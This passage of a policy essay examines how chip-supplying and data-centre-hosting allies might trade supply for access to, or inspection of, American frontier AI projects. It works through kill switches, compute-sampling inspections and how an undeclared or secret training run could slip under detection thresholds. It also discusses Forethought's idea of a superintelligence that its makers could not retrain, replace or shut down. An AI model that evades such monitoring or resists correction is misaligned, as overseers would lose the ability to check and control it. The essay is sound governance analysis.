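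The host would be left with powerful chips but would still need foreign suppliers for spare parts and software updates. This might suit a government that wanted its own compute, though it could scare off other investors. It would not let that government see what the American project was doing in the United States.

### American law in a foreign building

International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and, under the nationality principle, what its own citizens and companies do abroad. Both the Dutch and American governments can therefore regulate an American company's data centre in the Netherlands. American law can already compel American cloud companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

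Richardson and colleagues estimate that this reaches about 76 per cent of the world's data centre capacity. That includes the 54 per cent located in the United States and the 48 per cent of the remainder that American companies run. The estimate covers all kinds of data centres and is subject to the study's uncertainty about who operates them.

A government can have a legal claim to a data centre without controlling it. Dutch police, but not American police, can enter a building in the Netherlands. However, engineers in the United States can usually switch off the service that runs there, and Washington can order their employer to do it. Either government could therefore stop the work, but could not easily keep it running if the other objected.

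This exposes the host to retaliation. If it closed a centre that an American AI project used, Washington could tell American cloud companies to stop serving the host's banks and ministries, including from data centres in other countries. A host could reduce this risk by having a domestic company run its data centres, but Richardson and colleagues could confirm a domestic operator for only 11 per cent of the value they reviewed. Every AI project whose chips they could identify used American designs, so American export controls would still affect such a host.

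### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the Uptime Institute, a data centre research body, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies. The strikes show how suddenly losing hosted compute affects services.

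Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into zones, so that a fire or power cut in one does not stop the others. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once, so the usual backup plans did not work. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that banking and payment services failed.

Some customers recovered quickly. The Dubai ride-hailing company Careem moved its systems overnight, according to daily.dev's summary of an Ars Technica article. The newsletter EnterpriseAM moved its website to another Amazon region and restored the missing data by hand from its office computers.

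Customers without copies elsewhere did much worse. In September, six months after the strikes, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was still effectively offline, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon had waived an estimated $150 million in charges by about the end of April.

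Most of the known harm from the strikes fell on people and businesses in the Gulf. The US military uses Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but did not disclose whether the strikes had affected its work, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers*. There is no report that the strikes delayed training of an American frontier model. A shutdown order would probably also hurt local users first, but it would do less damage than a drone strike because the data would survive.

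#### A less attractive place to build

In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed its location, near the air base at Al Dhafra. The UAE has since been revising its plans for the campus. Four people familiar with the project told Reuters that it would probably become a network of sites across the country instead of one ten-square-mile site. Officials were also considering air defences and underground halls. G42 said work was going ahead as planned.

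These risks weaken the UAE's bargaining position. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that, before the war, a data centre in the UAE was worth 3.5 per cent more over its lifetime than one in the United States. If the war delayed construction by six months and raised building and insurance costs, it would be worth 1.7 per cent less. A longer war could make it worth 7.8 per cent less. For a new data centre, the cost of the best workaround, *w*, is what the developer loses by building elsewhere. On these figures, the war may have reduced *w* to nothing, provided the United States has room for the centre.

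### Whether the United States has room

Electricity is the main limit on how much compute the United States can house. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centres will probably use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. The American grid has about 1,250 gigawatts of generating capacity, but between 2000 and 2023 it added only the equivalent of about 50 gigawatts of steady supply. In 2023 a new power source took an average of five years to connect, compared with less than two in the early 2000s. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive.

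Many developers avoid the queue by burning gas on site. This usually takes one to two years to arrange, but GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has sold out through 2028. Public opposition is also growing. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that some states are considering moratoriums on new data centres and that some counties already have them.

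So far these obstacles have not stopped construction. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) forecasts that American capacity will double in three years and counts about 45 gigawatts of planned additions. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the five largest AI data centres planned for completion by 2028 are all American.

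The work that matters most for AGI needs only part of the world's AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than a quarter of what was running at the end of 2025. If AI used 100 gigawatts worldwide in 2030, a quarter would be 25 gigawatts, which would fit within the planned American additions. If power ran short, Washington could give these companies priority and let other work go abroad.

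A shortage of computing capacity could still help hosts indirectly, because a developer can often use the same chips for training or for customers. Suppose it uses 4 gigawatts for training at home, 3 for customers at home and 3 for customers abroad. If the hosts close the 3 abroad and there is no spare capacity elsewhere, the developer must either halve the capacity it uses for customers or cut training from 4 gigawatts to 1. If it can find 3 spare gigawatts at home, it only has to move the work.

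Such pressure would work only if American companies had much more compute abroad than they do now and several hosts acted together. Brookings warns that hosts could gain "structural leverage" if the United States came to depend on foreign sites that were costly to replace, but it doubts that data centres will ever be as concentrated as chipmaking is in Taiwan.

That dependence would also take years to develop. A British data centre approved in December 2026 would open in about October 2029, near the end of the two to three years in which Demis Hassabis expects AGI. If AGI takes longer, a host country with little leverage today could still write inspection terms into its permits while developers are looking for electricity, and have those terms in force before the United States depends on the data centres there.

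## Proposals of 2025 and 2026 to make allied supply conditional

Several researchers have proposed that allies use what they supply as leverage over American AI. Most want the allies to demand access to American models, and only a few want them to demand any say in how developers build those models.

Access to frontier models became a pressing worry in 2026. In April the American developer Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a short list of organisations, all in the United States. Anton Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026) recounts that Washington intervened when Anthropic wanted to lengthen the list. An executive order then gave the US government exclusive access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before their release. In June an export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI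 agency*, the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

Abecassis and colleagues describe a dilemma for countries deciding whether to rely on American or Chinese AI. Those that do can lose access to it or have to accept bad terms to keep it, while those that don't may fall behind in their economies and defences.

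### Chips in exchange for access

Forethought, a research group on the transition to advanced AI, published the boldest plan in 2026. The group expects American companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in American data centres and under American jurisdiction. Other countries could then become economically and militarily irrelevant. But Forethought argues that the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China, so allies should keep supplying it and demand access to frontier AI in return. Under the plan, their companies would get the same terms as American ones, and their armed forces would get access comparable to the US military's.

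Access might be enough to keep these countries prosperous. AI needs factories, skilled workers and established suppliers to produce most of its value, and many of these are outside the United States. If AI developers also compete on price, much of the gain could go to their foreign customers.

Forethought suggests that allies could make a cut-off damaging to the Americans by hosting data centres, buying large stakes in the developers and using their models widely. Allies would also need another supplier of frontier AI, and Forethought sees China as the only candidate. The final threat would be to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States, which Forethought admits is far outside what politicians would consider today.

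In this exchange, the allies have to supply their chips before superintelligence exists, and Washington might not need the allies afterwards. Forethought therefore suggests that the allies demand kill switches that could disable American data centres if Washington broke the deal.

The second stage of the plan is a fallback in case the allies lose their economic and military power anyway. The allies would insist that American superintelligence be built to refuse any order to attack other states or interfere with their sovereignty. This would not limit how rich the United States could become. But the restriction would hold only if Americans could not retrain the AI, replace it or destroy the computers it ran on, which amounts to giving the AI lasting military and political power. Forethought concedes that Americans might find this insane, and compares verifying such a commitment to predicting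 who would win a civil war.

The second stage is also hard to believe because a government that could dominate the world would have little reason to give up that option, and one still far from that point might not understand what it was being asked to give up. More modestly, Forethought wants allies to press now to see the written rules governing how AI used by the US government behaves. That would be a form of oversight, though it is a small part of the plan.

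### Leicht's industrial bottlenecks

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, had made a milder case in January 2025. *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* argued that as intelligence becomes cheap, the things AI cannot supply by itself become more valuable, including lithography machines, robots, industrial data and factories that can turn a design into a product. Leicht thought a middle power should build up its strength in one of these areas and use it to bargain early, because the terms will get worse as AI advances. Germany or Japan, for example, could offer Washington an industrial base that American AI would make far more productive.

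By 2026 he was also recommending deals that trade compute for access. He told 80,000 Hours that a host country would get a gigawatt data centre built within one to two years, and in return the developer would promise to sell there whatever it sold in the United States. He prefers contracts with companies to treaties with Washington, because treaties can drag in unrelated disputes. For example, the US government brought up food safety standards during talks on a British-American technology deal. A developer that had invested in a British data centre would have its own reasons to lobby against cutting Britain off.

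Leicht's interviewer, Tom Reed, doubted that lobbying would matter much in a crisis. Leicht answered that equal access protects against commercial discrimination more than against security restrictions. The June shutdown of Anthropic's Fable model did not violate equal access, because Americans had lost the model too.

Leicht also thinks a country that hosts American bases or makes vital exports might get access without building data centres. The history of base access gives this limited support. In 1973, Portugal got little more than a promise to consult in return for letting the United States use Lajes.

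### Allies as partners in an American project

A joint project would put the suppliers inside the organisation that builds the AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield models such a project on the F-35 fighter, for which allies shared the costs and received limited access to the technology. If Washington tried to exclude them, they could put their chips, energy and researchers into a project of their own, which would at least slow the American one relative to China's. But Belfield calls this a second-best option with doubtful credibility. The East Asian suppliers depend on American protection, and he doubts that Britain or France could replace it.

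Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions in a joint project. The allies could raise concerns ("voice") or leave ("exit"). On paper, Britain's joint-decision understanding on bases gives it more say than that. Because the computers would be in the United States, an ally that left could withhold future contributions but could not take back the chips it had already helped to provide.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving allies votes in an organisation modelled on Intelsat, which Western governments set up to run communications satellites. The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, and would need its approval and supervision to exceed a set amount of computing.

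The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to take ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting the values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so any four could block a major decision. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which Forethought includes because the chip industry depends on them, could do so together.

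The draft treaty attached to the proposal is weaker, because it omits the requirement for the founders' agreement. Companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the shares but could not vote. If they bought the full 23 per cent and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77. That is 67.5 per cent, just over two-thirds, so without the omitted requirement the allies could not stop Washington from taking even major decisions alone.

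### Kill switches as a guarantee

Kill switches would extend the allies' leverage to the chips a project already has, which it would keep if they only withheld new ones. Under the Intelsat proposal, half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could use the model.

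In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a similar arrangement between the United States and China, in a scenario called Plan A. Each country could disable the other's new data centres if their agreement collapsed. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries might also build data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that destroying them would be less likely to start a war.

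*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A gives the two governments no option between shouting at each other and destroying each other's computers. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, but nobody has a comparable signal for dangerous AI, and experts would probably disagree about whether they were seeing it. A country that relied less on AI than its rival might also use the switches to gain an advantage. A co-author of the plan replied that even a loosely organised deal would be better than none, and invited suggestions for a better one.

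If any one of nine allied leaders could destroy the data centres alone, and each had a 1 per cent chance a year of doing so by mistake or for a bad reason, the risk of losing them would be almost 9 per cent a year. If all nine had to agree, the United States could block any action against itself. Requiring six of the nine to agree would avoid both problems, but destroying the data centres would still cut off the allies' own businesses and hospitals, so they might not dare to do it.

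A switch that only paused the chips would be easier to use. Belfield describes chips that would not begin a large training run until every party had approved it cryptographically. An ally could then block a run by withholding its approval, much as Spain kept its bases out of the Iran war by withholding authorisation. But engineers would have to develop this feature and build it into new chips, and the millions already installed would lack it.

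### What oversight would need

A deal for access is easy to check, because a company in Seoul can tell whether it can buy a model that is on sale in California. Oversight requires outsiders to find out things that a developer may prefer to hide, so a contract for it needs more provisions for verification.

First, the inspectors need something they can observe. They can estimate how much computing went into training a model, though they cannot directly measure how dangerous it will be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limiting training compute and tracking chips. The necessary tools do not fully exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checks on AI development in data centres appear possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. The checks would need specialised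 monitoring hardware in the data centres, and a separate centre that both sides trusted to analyse the results without exposing secrets. Plan A estimates that the monitoring would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre.

The contract also has to define a breach as something inspectors can see, such as an undeclared training run above a set size or a refusal to let them in. A term like "unsafe training" would lead to endless argument. The size limit would have to fall over time, because better methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computing.

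The response should grow with the severity of the breach. Nobody would believe a threat to stop all chip shipments over a late report, so a contract with no smaller penalty would leave small breaches unpunished. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes measures that range from shared off-switches to intervention by a single state in extreme cases. Several suppliers also have to take part, because Washington could put overwhelming pressure on a single supplier.

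### A supply contract with inspectors

In a hypothetical contract that combines these parts, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands guarantee an American project priority for new chips. The project has chips equivalent to 3 million H100s, and its stock doubles every nine months. In return for priority, it declares every training run of more than 10^27 calculations, the limit in Forethought's draft treaty, and lets inspectors sample its work.

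Each day the monitoring hardware takes 500 random samples, and the trusted centre checks whether they match the declared work. About five fail because of ordinary faults. The contract treats more than 20 failures in a day as a breach.

**Detection.** If the project starts an undeclared run on a tenth of its chips, about 55 samples will fail on the first day, and the inspectors are almost certain to notice. If it uses only 2 per cent of its chips, about 15 samples a day will fail, and no single day will count as a breach. But at a realistic 400 trillion calculations a second per chip, the smaller run would take 16 months to reach the limit. The inspectors would see the higher average number of failures long before then, so the contract should also have them count failures over several weeks.

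In the partial refusal scenario, the project has two weeks to explain itself, but it cites national security and keeps the inspectors out. The suppliers then withhold a quarter of its new chips for three months, half for the next three and all of them after that. The table leaves out the lag between delivering a chip and using it.

| Months since the refusal began | Share of new chips withheld in the latest three months | Compute compared with plan | Months behind |
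|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A quarter | 95% | 0.7 |
| 6 | Half | 86% | 2 |
| 9 | All | 68% | 5 |

The refusal comes too late to affect the run that provoked it. Using a tenth of the project's chips, the run passes the limit after 96 days, when the project is only about 5 per cent short of its planned compute and none of the run's own chips have been affected. The suppliers can only threaten the project's later work, which gives them no leverage if this run produces AGI.

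**Retaliation and outcome.** Washington responds by delaying air-defence missiles for Taiwan and South Korea, as it reportedly threatened to do to Saudi Arabia. Suppose each month of delay harms the project by 10 arbitrary units, and letting the inspectors back in harms it by 15. The suppliers have to hold out for nearly five months before the delay does more harm than the inspections. If Taiwan and South Korea give in after two months, the project is two weeks behind, a loss of 5 units, so it keeps the inspectors out. The Dutch could continue to withhold lithography machines, but that would take much longer to harm the project.

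If Washington expected the suppliers to hold out for nine months, it would do better to admit the inspectors on the first day and lose 15 instead of 50. The outcome therefore depends on how long each side thinks the other will last. Taiwan and South Korea could strengthen their position by stocking up on missiles before they signed. The contract could also require a complete stop in supply if Washington retaliated against any member. Within six weeks, the project would lose as much from that stop as from the inspections.

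### Why chip suppliers differ from air bases

A joint refusal is vulnerable because Washington can reward the first country to leave it. Chatham House describes a strategy in which middle powers give up collective bargaining and commit fully to one superpower in exchange for guaranteed AI access and security. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* predicts that great powers will offer such exclusive deals in return for resources and manufacturing.

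But chip suppliers differ from countries with air bases. A refusal of bases works only if every suitable host joins it, because one willing host can replace another. Chips pass through several countries in turn, and a project needs all of them. If South Korea resumed its memory sales while Taiwan still refused to make the processors, Washington would gain little and so have little reason to reward South Korea.

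Suppose four countries each have an even, independent chance of giving in. If they are hosts that can replace one another, the refusal holds only if all four refuse, a chance of 1 in 16. If each supplies a different essential step, the refusal holds unless all four give in, a chance of 15 in 16.

In practice, the suppliers' position is less favourable, because American pressure would hit several of them at once and they would watch one another for signs of weakness. Some are also easier to do without than others, and Taiwan, the hardest to replace, depends heavily on American protection. A coalition would do best to strengthen the suppliers that Washington could most easily threaten.

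*The Future's Not Set*, by guywj, reports that Judith Dada outlined a coalition in *The Economist* after the June shutdown. Like most of these proposals, hers seeks access. The coalition would combine Dutch, South Korean and Japanese chip technology with Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. Energy and data are easier to replace than chip technology, so Canada, Norway and Germany would add money and political weight more than the power to stop a project.

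### A growing American lead

Leicht and Forethought both warn that allies will lose leverage as American AI improves. Leicht partly answers his own warning by arguing that if AI mainly multiplies what an economy can already produce, allied factories will become more valuable to Washington as AI improves.

This helps an ally that wants to trade but does not give it more power to coerce. Suppose American industry produces 100 and allied industry adds 20. If AI makes both ten times as productive, the allies add 200, but American industry produces 1,000. The allies' share of the total is still one-sixth, and it would shrink if the United States used its AI to build factories of its own.

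Allies could also lose the advantage of controlling chips if AI improves its own software, because it could then advance without waiting many months for new chips and data centres. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher interviewed in ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, considers this kind of improvement the most politically destabilising.

The usual reply is that allies should bargain early, while the United States still needs them, but they may lack a motive to do so. Forethought argues in its Intelsat proposal that extreme threats would become more plausible if governments believed superintelligence was close, but thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity. Allied leaders who see it that way would be unlikely to risk their alliance over it. By the time they are frightened enough to do so, they may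 have lost much of their leverage. A modest inspection clause in an ordinary supply contract would be easier to win early, because neither side would have to believe in superintelligence to sign it.

### The threat to supply China

Forethought wants allies to have a credible option of turning to China. If Taiwan did so, it would be arming the country most likely to attack it. Japan and South Korea would risk losing American protection while strengthening a powerful neighbour. Europe is farther from China but depends on the United States for its defence against Russia.

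The threat makes even less sense as a way to get oversight. A government that fears AGI would, by carrying it out, help a second project that it probably could not inspect either, so Washington could reasonably conclude that the government was bluffing. Forethought replies in the Intelsat proposal that a threat needs little credibility if the demand is small, because Washington would rather grant the demand than take even a slight risk. That might work for a demand to admit a few inspectors, but not for a right to halt a training run.

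Allies could build their own frontier model instead. Leicht estimates this would cost them about $500 billion over four years, and he doubts any finance ministry would pay its share. They could also threaten to supply neither the United States nor China. They would lose sales by doing so, but it would fit their stated concern and not help China.

### American self-sufficiency and secret projects

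Every threat gives Washington a reason to build more at home, even if the allies never carry it out. Lawfare advises middle powers to look for positions in the supply chain that the United States and China can't easily replicate or bypass. Leicht thinks such positions give them time, since no bottleneck lasts forever. A contract that guaranteed the Americans priority for chips would provoke them less than a bare threat, because it would give them a more secure supply than they have now. They might value the guarantee enough to accept the inspections.

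A secret project is a harder problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that under Plan A the two superpowers would locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a project hidden among the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But on Epoch AI's estimate of chip sales up to the end of 2025, the remaining 1.5 per cent is equivalent to 300,000 H100s. That equals the tenth of the chips in the hypothetical contract, so a secret project could pass the draft treaty's limit in about three months. A limit of that size would not reliably keep large training runs in known data centres.

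The danger may also come from known data centres. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that a long pause would let chips and forbidden software methods pile up, and that a project that suddenly used them in secret could reach superintelligence within a week. Under the hypothetical contract, the project would then still have a week left to explain itself. Suppliers could not respond in time by withholding anything. Only a switch that worked within hours might help, and only if its holders would use it on the first suspicious reading.

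### What governments have signed

Governments have adopted very little of this. Plan A treats countries other than the United States and China as observers with almost no vote. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would bargain over their part in such an agreement. No ally has yet publicly offered Washington chips in exchange for inspections, or threatened to withhold them if there are no inspections.

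The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

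The phrase "where appropriate" makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the promise on testing, and the reported terms don't tie the supply of chips to that promise. But OpenAI and Anthropic signed without any ally threatening their supplies. A supplier could ask both companies to name the tests and dates in their next contract for data centres or chips, and make later deliveries depend on the results.
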